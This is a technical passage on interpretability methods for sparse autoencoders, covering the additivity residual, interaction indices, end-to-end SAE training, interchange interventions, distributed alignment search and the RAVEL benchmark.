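Real networks are rarely exactly additive, so researchers need a measure of how close they come. One way is to find the sum of single-feature effects that best predicts the output over all the subsets, and see how much variation it misses:

additivity residual = mean of (g(S) − best sum)² / variance of g(S)

The best sum is a constant plus one number for each feature kept, chosen to minimize the mean squared error. The residual is 0 when the effects are perfectly additive, and 1 when knowing which features are kept doesn't help predict the output unless the prediction includes their interactions. Ma and colleagues, who introduced this use of the residual for SAEs, found medians of about 1.5% to 8% in language models at the layers they mainly studied.

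Suppose each of two features is kept half the time, so that all four subsets are equally likely:

| Features kept | AND | Best sum | OR | Best sum | XOR | Best sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First only | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

For AND, the best sum is off by 0.25 on every subset, so the mean squared error is 1/16. The variance is 3/16, which gives a residual of 1/3. OR has the same error and variance, so its residual is also 1/3. For XOR, the best sum is the average output, so the residual is 1.

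Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, explain why AND and OR get the same score. If x and y are 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, then:

AND = (x + y − XOR) / 2

OR = (x + y + XOR) / 2

A conjunction of two features and a pair of features that can substitute for each other can both be written as a sum of single effects plus an interaction. The interaction has the same size in both cases but opposite signs. The residual depends only on the size, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. Researchers need the outputs for all four combinations of the features to tell them apart.

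*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012) gives a quicker method for larger groups. It writes each feature as +1 or −1 and expands the output into products of features. When all subsets are equally likely, the variance is the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out the constant. A three-way AND is (1 + x)(1 + y)(1 + z)/8, which multiplies out to a constant, three single features, three pairs and one triple, all with coefficients of 1/8. The single features account for 3/7 of the variance, so the residual is 4/7. Adding pairwise terms to the prediction would reduce the residual to 1/7. For an AND of n features, the residual without pairwise or higher terms is 1 − n/(2ⁿ − 1), which is 99% for ten features.

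Pairwise terms do not always improve the prediction. For example, the majority of three features is 1 when at least two are present. Its residual is 1/4, all of it from the three-way interaction. When the third feature is absent, the first two act as an AND, with a pairwise difference of 1. When it is present, they act as an OR, with a difference of −1. These differences average to 0, so the best pairwise prediction is no better than the best additive one, even though each pair interacts whether the remaining feature is present or absent.

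An output that can only be 0 or 1 cannot be exactly additive unless it depends on at most one feature. If two features each raised it from 0 to 1, together they would have to raise it to 2. A theorem by Friedgut, Kalai and Naor extends this to approximate additivity. If a sum of single-feature effects approximates such an output with small squared error, the output is close to a constant or a function of one feature. It is therefore unreasonable to expect additive effects on a later feature that only switches on or off. Graded outputs, such as logits, are better candidates for additivity.

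### How the score depends on the intervention

Keeping each feature half the time is a choice. If an experimenter instead keeps each feature independently with probability p, the interaction in a two-way AND accounts for p²(1 − p)² of the variance, which is p²(1 − p²) in total. The residual is therefore:

p²(1 − p)² / (p²(1 − p²)) = (1 − p) / (1 + p)

The same calculation for OR gives p/(2 − p).

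| Probability of keeping each feature | AND | OR | XOR | Three-way AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

When p is 0.9, both features are usually present, and removing one turns the AND off. Both are removed too rarely to affect the fit much, so the AND looks nearly additive. When p is 0.1, the features are hardly ever present together, so an OR nearly equals their sum. *Friedgut-Kalai-Naor theorem for slices of the Boolean cube* (Filmus, 2014) shows that this is a real limit on the theorem, because for small p an output can be close to a sum and still depend on several features.

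A residual of 5% could therefore mean that the features barely interact, or that the experimenter rarely tried the combinations that would reveal the interaction. Comparisons between dictionaries should use the same p. A residual of exactly 0 is safer to interpret, because it stays 0 for every p between 0 and 1.

The measured interaction also depends on how features are removed. Suppose the output is the product ab, with a = 3 and b = 1. If removal sets a feature to 0, the output is 0 unless both are present, so the whole output of 3 is interaction. If removal sets a feature to a typical value of 2, the output is 4 with neither feature, 6 with only a, 2 with only b and 3 with both, so the pairwise difference is 3 − 6 − 2 + 4 = −1.

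Fumagalli and colleagues compare three ways to replace removed features. The experimenter can use fixed values, draw values from the data without regard to the features kept, or draw them from cases that match the features kept. The second method can create combinations that never occur. The third avoids this, but if the features are correlated, even a purely linear function will appear to have interactions, because a kept feature carries information about a removed one. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that an interaction has a definite size only relative to a distribution of inputs.

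### Shapley values and interaction indices

Game theorists use the same expansion to divide a payoff among players, where g(S) is what a coalition S can earn. The Shapley value splits each coefficient equally among the players involved. In an AND, each feature gets 1/2. In an OR, each feature gets 1 for its own effect and half of the pair's −1, which also makes 1/2. In an XOR, each feature gets 0, so a ranking by Shapley value would put both last even though changing either one always changes the output.

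Interaction indices give scores to pairs and larger groups as well. With only two features, the usual ones all equal the pairwise difference. With more, they average it over the possible backgrounds in different ways, which Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, compare. For one pair in a three-way AND, the results are:

| Score for one pair in a three-way AND | Value |
|---|---|
| Coefficient in the expansion | 0 |
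| Shapley-Taylor index | 1/3 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1/2 |
| Faith-Shap index | 1/2 |

The expansion has a separate term for the triple, so each pair's score is 0. The Shapley-Taylor index, when computed only up to pairs, divides the triple's value of 1 equally among the three pairs. Faith-Shap uses the single and pairwise scores that best predict the output of every subset, while matching the outputs for the empty and full sets exactly. It gives each pair 1/2 and each single feature −1/6, so the six scores sum to 1. Scores from the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices do not generally sum to the total output.

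The Banzhaf index is the most closely related to the residual. It averages the pairwise difference over all backgrounds with equal weight, and when p is 1/2, each pair adds one sixteenth of its squared Banzhaf index to the unexplained variance. Shapley-type weights favour very small and very large subsets, which makes the presence of one feature depend statistically on the presence of others. The variance then no longer splits into separate single-feature, pairwise and higher-order parts.

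An index helps identify which features interact, and the residual measures how much interaction there is overall, so neither can replace the other. Ma and colleagues point out that interactions among larger groups of features can change the residual without changing any of the best-fitting single-feature effects, so measuring the residual requires testing actual combinations.

### Interactions that disappear in other coordinates

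Suppose again that a later variable computes the product ab. With a and b as features, it is all interaction. But the product also equals:

ab = (a + b)²/4 − (a − b)²/4

This is a function of a + b plus a function of a − b. If a dictionary uses those two combinations as its features, their effects add exactly. With a = 3 and b = 1, the first contributes 4 and the second −1, for a total of 3.

The same trick works for any single output made only of squares and pairwise products, since some rotation of the coordinates always removes the products. A low residual for one output is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has the right features. If a is colour and b is shape, each rotated feature mixes the two, so any other part of the network that reads colour alone would have to combine both features.

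Testing several outputs makes this kind of accident less likely. Suppose the network also computes a² − b². This is additive in a and b, but in the rotated coordinates it is the product (a + b)(a − b). No rotation makes both outputs additive, so a researcher would have to accept an interaction in one of them, and the features a and b are no better than the rotated ones.

At the other extreme, additivity can be too easy to satisfy. If everything after the chosen layer is linear, the effects of any set of features add up, even if they are arbitrary mixtures of the features the network was supposed to have. Ma and colleagues prove that the residual is always 0 in this case. A low residual therefore helps to choose between dictionaries only when the later computation is nonlinear enough for the choice to affect the residual.

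Lachapelle and colleagues prove that if the true function from hidden variables to images is additive and sufficiently nonlinear, any additive model that reconstructs the images perfectly must separate the same groups of variables, at least locally. The model may reorder the groups or use different coordinates within them. This gives some support to the idea that additivity can reveal real structure. However, the theorem also assumes that the model has exactly as many variables as the data and that different values always produce different images. SAEs for language models meet neither condition, and their reconstructions are imperfect.

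### Interactions that disappear on a log scale

Whether features interact can also depend on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose one feature doubles an output and another triples it, so the output is 1 with neither feature, 2 with only the first, 3 with only the second and 6 with both. The pairwise difference is 2 and the residual is 1/14. On a logarithmic scale, the effects are exactly additive.

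Anyone analyzing a language model has to make this choice, because the model converts logits into probabilities. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, the logit for the first against the second is −6, and each of two features adds 4. The features don't interact on the logit scale. But the probability of the first token is 0.2% with neither feature, 12% with only one and 88% with both, which looks rather like an AND. The residual on the probability scale is 21%.

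Neither scale is simply correct, since the logit is closer to what the network calculates and the probability determines how often each token appears. But some interactions remain under any rescaling that keeps different values different. An AND produces one value when both features are present and another in every other case. Such a rescaling preserves that pattern, so it cannot make an AND additive. It cannot make an OR or XOR additive either.

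### One latent for every input

A dictionary can make every output additive by memorizing the inputs, with a separate latent for each input that has strength 1 on that input and 0 on all others. Any function is then a sum over latents, with each latent's strength multiplied by the output for its input. XOR, for example, needs four latents with effects 0, 1, 1 and 0. Only one latent is active at a time, so latents never interact and the residual is 0.

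This dictionary is at the memorized end of the spectrum from individual examples to true primitives, and it explains nothing about how the network works. Minimising the additivity residual alone would therefore push a dictionary towards memorization, as minimising the number of active latents can.

One remedy is to penalize large dictionaries. Ayonrinde and colleagues estimate that describing an activation takes at most L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits, where L0 is the number of active latents, B is the number of bits per strength and D is the total number of latents. At 7 bits per strength, a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, needs about 1,405 bits per token. A dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens has only one active at a time, but identifying it takes 1,999 bits, for a total of 2,006. (Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993, apparently because they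 multiplied by the 7 bits instead of adding them.) The SAE's description is shorter partly because it loses some information, but neither figure includes the bits needed to store the dictionary, which in the second case would have a number of entries about 600 digits long.

Another comparison, on images of handwritten digits, used SAEs with the same reconstruction error. The widest and sparsest dictionaries learned features that looked like whole digits from the training data, and the densest learned small fragments. The dictionary with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits could share.

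The same calculation can show how making an AND additive changes the number of bits needed to describe which latents are active. Two features A and B can be replaced by three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together, at most one of which is active at a time. An AND of A and B then depends on only the third latent. If A and B are independent and each is present half the time, the description takes 2 bits with the original two latents and about 2.4 with the three. If A and B nearly always occur together, the three latents take fewer bits. But the number of bits depends only on how often A and B occur together, not on whether the later layers use the combination.

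Another remedy is to test the dictionary on new combinations, since a dictionary with one latent per training input has no latent for any of them. Lachapelle and colleagues ran such a test on images of two balls at different heights. The training images never showed both balls in the upper half. On images that did, the heights inferred by an additive model had an average rank correlation of 89.5% with the true heights, compared with 73.7% for a model without the additive constraint. They left out images in which one ball hid part of the other, because the pixels where the balls overlap depend on both positions together, which an additive model cannot represent.

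## Training a dictionary through the rest of the network

Braun and colleagues introduced end-to-end SAEs in 2024 so that training would take the later layers into account. An end-to-end SAE has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an ordinary one, but it is trained to produce a vector from which the rest of the network reaches the same output, even if that vector doesn't match the original activation.

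### Three losses

In each training step, the network first processes a text normally and gives a probability distribution y for the next token. The SAE's output x̂ then replaces the activation x at layer l, and the later layers run again to give a new distribution ŷ. The error is the KL divergence between ŷ and y. Its gradient passes back through the later layers to the SAE, but only the SAE's weights change.

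Braun and colleagues compared three losses, where z is the list of latent strengths:

Ordinary: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

End-to-end: KL(ŷ, y) + λ‖z‖₁

End-to-end with downstream reconstruction: KL(ŷ, y) + λ‖z‖₁ + β/(L − l) · Σₖ ‖xₖ − x̂ₖ‖²

In the last loss, L is the number of layers and the sum runs over the layers after l. The vector xₖ is the activation at layer k without the SAE inserted, x̂ₖ is the activation at that layer with it inserted, and β sets the weight of the extra term.

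The end-to-end loss solves some of the earlier toy problems. In the block that computes x², a single latent along the one direction that matters can reproduce the output exactly, so giving an end-to-end SAE more latents for the nine unused directions would not lower the loss. When the activation is (10, 1) and the next layer ignores the 10, an end-to-end SAE can output (0, 1) without penalty.

The downstream term partly undoes this. It leaves out layer l, so the SAE has some freedom to drop what the later layers do not use. But the residual stream carries most of its contents forward, so the unused 10 would still be present at the next layer, where an SAE that dropped it would have a squared error of 100. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the term may encourage features that matter less to the output. They added it because they were worried that matching only the output would let the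 SAE change how the network computes that output.

### The GPT-2 experiment

The main experiment used the residual stream of GPT-2 small just before layer 6, and about 410 million tokens of web text. To compare the three kinds of SAE, Braun and colleagues picked one of each with a similar effect on the network's loss:

| | Ordinary | End-to-end | End-to-end with downstream reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
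| Latents active per token (L0) | 69.4 | 27.5 | 36.8 |
| Live latents | 26,000 | 22,000 | 15,000 |
| Increase in cross-entropy loss | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.125 |
| Training time | 4 h 45 min | 11 h 20 min | 11 h 24 min |

A latent counts as live if it activates at least once in 500,000 tokens. The ordinary SAE needed about two and a half times as many active latents as the end-to-end one to reach the same loss. At equal L0, both end-to-end versions raised the loss by less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. Giving the ordinary SAE a larger dictionary or twice as much data barely helped, so a lack of computing power doesn't fully explain its disadvantage.

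End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. The ratio was highest at layer 2, where most of the network still has to run after the SAE, and lowest at layer 10.

Training through the rest of the network did not make the features harder to interpret, at least in the version with downstream reconstruction. GPT-4 Turbo wrote an explanation of each feature from five examples of text that activated it strongly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo used the explanation to predict the feature's activations on other text. With about 200 features scored per SAE, the downstream version's scores did not differ from those of ordinary SAEs with similar L0. Compared with ordinary SAEs with similar loss, it scored 0.08 higher at layer 2, 0.10 higher at layer 6, and about the same at layer 10.

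The end-to-end features were also less clustered. Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each latent's direction and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. On average, this similarity was 0.166 higher in the ordinary SAE than in the end-to-end one, and 0.04 higher than in the downstream version. Tight clusters are a sign of feature splitting, where several latents divide up one broader feature. For example, the ordinary SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases like "led by", "posted by" and "killed by", while the downstream version had latents for "by" or "from" in a wide range of contexts. But the downstream version seemed to have many more latents than the ordinary SAE for the marker that separates documents.

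Layer 10 gave a clear example of an ordinary SAE using latents for something the rest of the network hardly uses. One cluster contained 593 latents from the ordinary SAE and only two from the downstream version. Its latents had no common meaning, but they all pointed partly away from the direction along which the activations vary most. The downstream version reproduced this direction well at the first token of a text (a correlation of 0.996 between input and output) and badly elsewhere (0.262). Braun and colleagues then replaced the activation's component in this direction, at every token except the first, with its value from other text. This changed the network's output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 leading principal components. The downstream version could reproduce the direction this badly partly because β was 0.05 at this layer, compared with 2.5 at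 layers 2 and 6.

### Reaching the same output by another path

Suppose that in a question about the capital of France, the activation at layer 6 represents France and layer 9 normally looks up Paris. An end-to-end SAE could learn a latent that recognises the question and writes the direction for Paris straight into the residual stream. The output would be right, but a researcher who studied this latent would be wrong about what the network does at layer 6. Braun and colleagues were worried about this kind of shortcut, as well as about features that exploit some transformation in a later layer that the network normally uses for another purpose or not at all. (Transcoders raise a similar concern, because they can copy a block's outputs by a different mechanism.)

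To look for such changes, they measured how far the activations at each later layer were from the originals. The purely end-to-end SAE had much larger errors than the ordinary one at every later layer, even though the two had almost the same effect on the loss. The downstream version had larger errors than the ordinary SAE at layer 6, but very similar errors in the later layers. So for GPT-2 small, the extra term kept the later activations close to the originals and preserved most of the reduction in L0.

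Large errors at later layers do not prove that the computation changed, because an SAE that correctly drops unused information will also have them. Some of the error came from scale. At layer 6, the end-to-end SAE's outputs were on average 31% as long as the original activations, compared with 56% for the downstream version and 92% for the ordinary SAE. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each attention or MLP block, so shrinking the whole vector has little immediate effect. But it does make the stream's existing contents smaller relative to what later layers add. Rescaling the activations before comparing them reduced the end-to-end errors considerably, but the overall pattern was much the same.

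Two purely end-to-end SAEs that differed only in their random seed learned quite different features, whereas ordinary SAEs and the downstream version learned similar features across seeds. If very different dictionaries can reproduce the output about equally well, matching the output is not enough to identify the features the network uses. The stability of the downstream version is reassuring, but it does not show that its features are the right ones, because ordinary SAEs are also stable even though their training does not involve the later layers.

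### Shorter training and adapted models

The GPT-2 timings understate how much computation end-to-end training takes. An ordinary SAE can train on stored activations, which researchers can shuffle and reuse for many SAEs. To collect them, the network only has to run up to the chosen layer. End-to-end training has to run the whole network forwards and part of it backwards for each SAE. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, estimated that for six SAEs at a middle layer, collecting the activations could take up to 48 times as much computation with end-to-end training as with ordinary training.

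Karvonen's alternative is to train an SAE in the ordinary way and add the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, usually between 0.5% and 10% of the total. The loss in this final phase is:

½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL)

The factor α is the current squared error divided by the current KL divergence, so the two terms always contribute equally. Short fine-tuning closed 20–50% of the gap in cross-entropy between the original network and the network with the SAE inserted. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, the fine-tuning matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active latents but did worse with 20.

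Google has since adopted the method for the few Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries that it trained end to end. McDougall and colleagues use a slightly more general loss, which lets them choose the weight of the KL divergence.

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted a frozen SAE and adapted the network instead. They added a small correction to the network's weight matrices, so that Wx became Wx + ABx, where A and B are thin matrices with few parameters, and trained only A and B to bring the output back towards that of the original network. This closed 30–55% of the gap in cross-entropy and reached a given loss 2 to 20 times faster than end-to-end training, although end-to-end training eventually reached a lower loss on Llama 3.2 1B. The method also helped when several SAEs were inserted at once, reducing the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven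 SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B.

Chen and colleagues checked whether the adapted network took another path and found no sign that it did, because the activations after the SAE were slightly closer to the originals than they had been without the correction. The larger problem is that the correction changes the network under study. If a latent has a clean, separate effect in the adapted network, the correction may have created that effect, so researchers would have to test for it again in the original network.

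Results from both methods suggest that much of the damage an ordinary SAE does to the output is easy to repair. Karvonen found that fine-tuning the SAE and adding small corrections after it together help little more than one of them alone, so they probably fix the same error. A rank-two correction to the SAE's weights, which can only shift its thousands of latents in a few shared ways, gave more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues got 88% of their improvement by adapting only the layer immediately after the SAE.

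A better output loss is therefore weaker evidence of better features. If a simple correction accounts for most of the improvement, the dictionary may still divide the activation in much the same way as before. Full end-to-end training can change the features much more, but that does not necessarily make them better.

### Scores on current benchmarks

Karvonen also compared the SAEs on SAEBench. The fully end-to-end SAEs had about the same cross-entropy as the others but notably lower scores on four tests:

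- RAVEL tests whether someone can use latents to change one attribute of a thing without changing others, such as a city's country but not its language.
- Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents for one category and checks that only the classifier for that category gets worse.
- Spurious correlation removal uses latents to remove a bias from a classifier.
- Feature absorption measures how often specific latents take over part of a general latent's job.

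These SAEs differed slightly from both of Braun and colleagues' versions because Karvonen kept the squared error at the SAE's own layer in the loss throughout training. Short fine-tuning improved RAVEL scores for ReLU SAEs but lowered them for TopK SAEs. Overall, the changes for TopK SAEs were small and inconsistent.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that two of these scores, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, can both get worse as an SAE trains, and recommends against using them to evaluate SAEs. RAVEL did better. Its main score had a standard deviation of 0.001 across five runs on the same SAE with different seeds, and was one of only seven scores out of 34 that could reliably distinguish slightly different SAE designs. It may still not measure the right thing, since Chanin had no way to check RAVEL against known features.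 The audit did not cover feature absorption.

The low RAVEL score is therefore the most serious of the four results, and RAVEL is also the test closest to separable reading. Karvonen suggests that end-to-end training may suffer because it cannot shuffle activations, so each batch contains many related tokens. But the ordinary SAEs in this comparison were apparently trained on the same data in the same order, so shuffling is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Karvonen also suggests that end-to-end features may be more faithful to the network but more entangled, because the network's own variables are entangled. If so, benchmarks built around human concepts would give the more accurate dictionary a lower score. Neither explanation has much direct evidence yet.

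The benchmark gains from adapting the network are also uncertain. Chen and colleagues reported their largest improvements on the two tests that Chanin rejects. The accuracy of classifiers that use a single latent rose by 0.028, from 0.732 to 0.760, but Chanin estimated that a difference below 0.035 on this test could be noise for another SAE at the same layer of the same model.

### What a low output loss does not show

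Braun and colleagues anticipate the objection that a measure stops being useful once people train on it. They answer that the goal is to explain the network's performance, so researchers should optimise for that directly. This is reasonable, since a dictionary that loses what the network needs cannot explain what the network does. But an end-to-end SAE is trained on its effect on the network's output, so that effect is no longer an independent check, as it is for an ordinary SAE, and researchers need another way to test whether the features are right.

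The choice of measure also matters, because cross-entropy can reward an SAE for changing the network's outputs. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained an SAE on activations from several layers of Llama 3.2 1B, choosing for each token the layer that seemed to matter most to the prediction. Inserting the SAE's reconstructions made the cross-entropy 0.20 lower than in the original network. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the SAE removing parts of the activation that do not help the prediction. However, their method uses the correct next token to choose the layer, so the choice itself could leak information about the answer. Under either explanation, the outputs differ from the original network's. KL divergence would count this difference as an error, which is a good reason to train on it instead of on cross-entropy.

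Even a KL divergence of zero is little evidence of how the later layers use each latent. In the coloured shapes example, the product and composed dictionaries both rebuild every activation exactly. Inserting either one leaves every later layer unchanged, so the KL divergence and the downstream error are both zero. Only the sparsity penalty differs. It is lower for the composed dictionary, so both end-to-end losses are lower for it too, even when the next layer reads colour and shape separately.

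End-to-end training does help if the later layers use colour and ignore shape. An ordinary SAE would still tend to learn the four combinations, because it has to rebuild the shape. An end-to-end SAE can drop the shape and represent each object with a red or blue latent at strength 1, which gives a smaller sparsity penalty than a composed latent at 1.41. The downstream term can reverse this result if the shape coordinate stays in the residual stream, because dropping the shape then adds an error of 1 at each later layer. With many later layers, these errors add about β to the loss in total, so the four combinations have the lower loss again once β is more than about 0.41λ.

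A perfect output score does not show that the latents' effects are additive either. If the next layer contains the red-square neuron, the product dictionary reproduces the neuron's value exactly on every object. But removing either the red latent or the square latent from a red square turns the neuron off, so their effects combine as an AND.

| Next layer | Dictionary | KL and downstream error | Strength per object | Separable reading | Additive effects |
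|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape variables | Product | 0 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Colour and shape variables | Composed | 0 | 1.41 | No | Yes |
| Red-square neuron | Product | 0 | 2 | Yes | No |

The KL divergence and the downstream error depend on the dictionary only through the complete reconstruction x̂, and the sparsity penalty depends only on the strengths. During training, the network never runs with one latent changed and the others left alone, so the losses don't favour a dictionary whose latents have separate or additive effects. Ma and colleagues found that real SAEs fall short of additivity, with a median residual above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour they tested, though none of their SAEs was end-to-end.

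End-to-end training may still make factorization easier to find, because it leaves fewer latents to connect and removes some that the network does not need. But a loss would need a term for the effects of individual latents, such as a penalty on their interactions, to favour the product dictionary when the next layer reads colour and shape separately. To check a finished dictionary, researchers have to change one feature at a time and predict what the rest of the network will do.

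## Swapping features between inputs: interchange interventions and causal abstraction

An interchange intervention patches part of an activation from one input into the network's run on another. It tests whether features have separate effects, which end-to-end losses do not measure. Before making any swaps, the experimenter writes down an algorithm that predicts the output after each one.

### When an algorithm is an abstraction of a network

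In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of values and a mechanism that computes its value from other variables. A neural network fits this definition, with neurons as the variables, and so does a short algorithm for the same task, which might have only two or three variables between its input and output. Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a fixed value and recomputing everything that depends on that variable.

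An alignment map specifies which part of a network's activation encodes each variable of the algorithm. The part can be a group of neurons. More generally, an invertible function rewrites the activation in new coordinates, and each variable gets its own group of these coordinates. A translation τ then maps the numbers in each group to a value of its variable, such as +1 to "red".

An interchange intervention needs a base input and a source input:

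1. Run the network on the source and record the part of the activation that encodes the variable.
2. Run the network on the base, but replace the same part with the recorded value.
3. Run the algorithm on the base, but give the variable the value it has on the source.
4. Compare the two outputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these interventions after which the outputs agree. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network under this alignment if, for every input x and every intervention i on the aligned parts:

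τ(state of the network on x after i) = state of the algorithm on τ(x) after τ(i)

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. Experiments usually test less than this, because they insert only values that come from real inputs and compare only the final outputs.

### Giving a red square the colour of a blue circle

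In the coloured shapes example, the activation is (colour, shape). Suppose the later layers contain a colour reader, a shape reader and the red-square neuron, ReLU(colour + shape − 1). The proposed algorithm has one variable for colour and one for shape, and the alignment map assigns one coordinate to each.

If the base input is a red square and the source input is a blue circle, swapping the colour changes the base's activation from (1, 1) to (−1, 1). The colour reader should then output blue, the shape reader should still output square, and the red-square neuron should turn off. If the shape reader's output also changed, the intervention would fail the test, even if the colour reader correctly output blue.

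The experimenter can also swap both parts at once, from two different sources:

| Base | Colour from | Shape from | New activation | Colour reader | Shape reader | Red-square neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | – | – | (1, 1) | red | square | 1 |
| Red square | Blue circle | – | (−1, 1) | blue | square | 0 |
| Red square | Blue circle | Red circle | (−1, −1) | blue | circle | 0 |
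| Blue circle | Red circle | Blue square | (1, 1) | red | square | 1 |

In the last row, the red-square neuron turns on even though it is off for all three of the original objects.

That row also shows why interchange interventions test whether the network reads features separately, but not whether their effects add. The algorithm can combine its variables in any way, including an AND, as long as it predicts the result. Giving the blue circle only the red colour or only the square shape leaves the neuron at 0, and giving it both raises the neuron to 1. The IIA is 100% even though the whole effect comes from the interaction between colour and shape.

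Interchange interventions can also distinguish the two dictionaries that end-to-end training could not. With the product dictionary, swapping the red and blue latents together changes only the colour. With the composed dictionary, the red square and the blue circle each activate a single latent. Swapping just one of these gives (0, 0), which is no object, and swapping both turns the red square into a blue circle. The other two latents are off for both objects, so swapping them does nothing, and no choice of composed latents produces a blue square.

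However, an IIA score must be compared with a baseline. Suppose the base and source are random objects, and the network's only output is the red-square neuron. A colour swap that had no effect on the network would still match the prediction 75% of the time, because the neuron is off for circles of either colour, and half of the swaps into squares replace a colour with the same colour.

### Distributed alignment search

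Researchers originally looked for variables in groups of neurons, trying one group after another. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which instead uses gradient descent to find directions.

They explain the problem with a tiny network that computes the AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. The network rotates the inputs by 20 degrees to get two hidden neurons, adds the neurons together and outputs "true" if the sum is above 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. Suppose an experimenter treats the first neuron as the first input, and runs the network on (0, 1) with that neuron set to the value it has on (1, 1). The output should be "true", because the swap is meant to change the first input to 1. But the neurons hold 0.60 and 0.94, which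 add up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false". If the experimenter undoes the rotation before swapping, each coordinate holds exactly one input and every swap gives the output that AND predicts.

The wrong alignment is easy to mistake for a nearly correct one. Across all 16 combinations of base and source, swapping the first neuron gives the predicted output 15 times, for an IIA of 94%. (A swap with no effect would score 75% here too.)

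DAS learns the rotation:

1. Choose a layer, and choose how many dimensions each variable gets.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation matrix R.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, and multiply both activations by R.
4. In the base's rotated activation, replace the coordinates assigned to the variable with the source's.
5. Multiply by the inverse of R to rotate back, and run the rest of the network.
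6. Measure the cross-entropy between the network's output and the output the algorithm predicts, and adjust R to reduce it.

Steps 3 to 6 repeat over many pairs of inputs. Only R changes, so the network under study stays the same. The effect of steps 3 to 5 on the activation is:

h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

Here P is the projection onto the subspace that R assigns to the variable. Everything perpendicular to the subspace keeps its value from the base.

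In the original experiments, Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network to take two pairs of objects and answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks each pair separately, then compares the results. With 16 neurons per layer, DAS found an alignment in the first layer with an IIA of 100%, while the best result from searching through groups of neurons was 60% and chance was 50%. The IIA dropped to 57% in the second layer and 50% in the third. A rival algorithm whose only variable was the identity of the first object never got above 55% in any layer. These figures are the best of three runs and were measured on the data used to train the rotation.

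A second experiment shows how 100% IIA can mislead. BERT, an early Google language model, had to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs from it by a single word, such as "taxi" instead of "car". The algorithm had one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and one for whether the first word implies the second. DAS found a perfect alignment for both. But when Geiger and colleagues searched inside the subspace aligned with the relation between the words, they could split it into one part for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 98%. So the layer they examined stored the two words, and later layers computed the relation between them. In the first experiment, the same search inside the subspace for "the first pair match" did no better than chance, so that network had computed the equality.

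A subspace can therefore pass the test for a variable just by containing everything the later layers need to compute it. To find out whether the network has already computed the variable, researchers also have to test the quantities it could be computed from.

### RAVEL

The end-to-end SAEs in Karvonen's comparison did badly on *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which applies interchange interventions to facts in language models. *RAVEL* covers five types of entity, each with at least four attributes. The largest group has 3,552 cities, with their country, language, continent, timezone, latitude and longitude.

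Suppose a researcher has a candidate feature for a city's continent. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the feature with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". With the same replacement, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The benchmark scores both requirements:

Cause = share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value

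Iso = share of swaps that leave another attribute at the base's value, averaged over the other attributes

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

Both parts of the score are necessary. Suppose two cities differ in every attribute. Swapping nothing gives a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1, while swapping everything about the city gives a Cause of 1 and an Iso of 0, so each gets a Disentangle score of 0.5. A perfect score may be impossible. If a model works out a city's continent from its country, no swap can make the model place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. Huang and colleagues accept this and treat a failure to separate two attributes as possible evidence about how the model stores them.

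Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama 2 7B, using either entities or prompts that the methods had not seen in training. Multi-task DAS (MDAS), which trains a subspace to change the target attribute and preserve the others, performed best. It beat an SAE with 16,384 latents, but the comparison favours MDAS because its training objective is close to what the benchmark measures. The SAE was trained without labels, and they used a classifier to choose latents that predicted the attribute, which need not be the ones that influence the answer. Swapping SAE latents also introduces reconstruction error, as they point out, whereas the rotation used in MDAS loses no information.

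*SAEBench* tests SAEs more fairly by training a mask to choose which latents to swap. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), the broadest comparison, tested methods for locating an algorithm's variables inside language models. DAS, which uses supervision to find a subspace, still did best, and SAE latents did no better than neurons. The second result is more worrying, because researchers adopted SAEs to improve on neurons.

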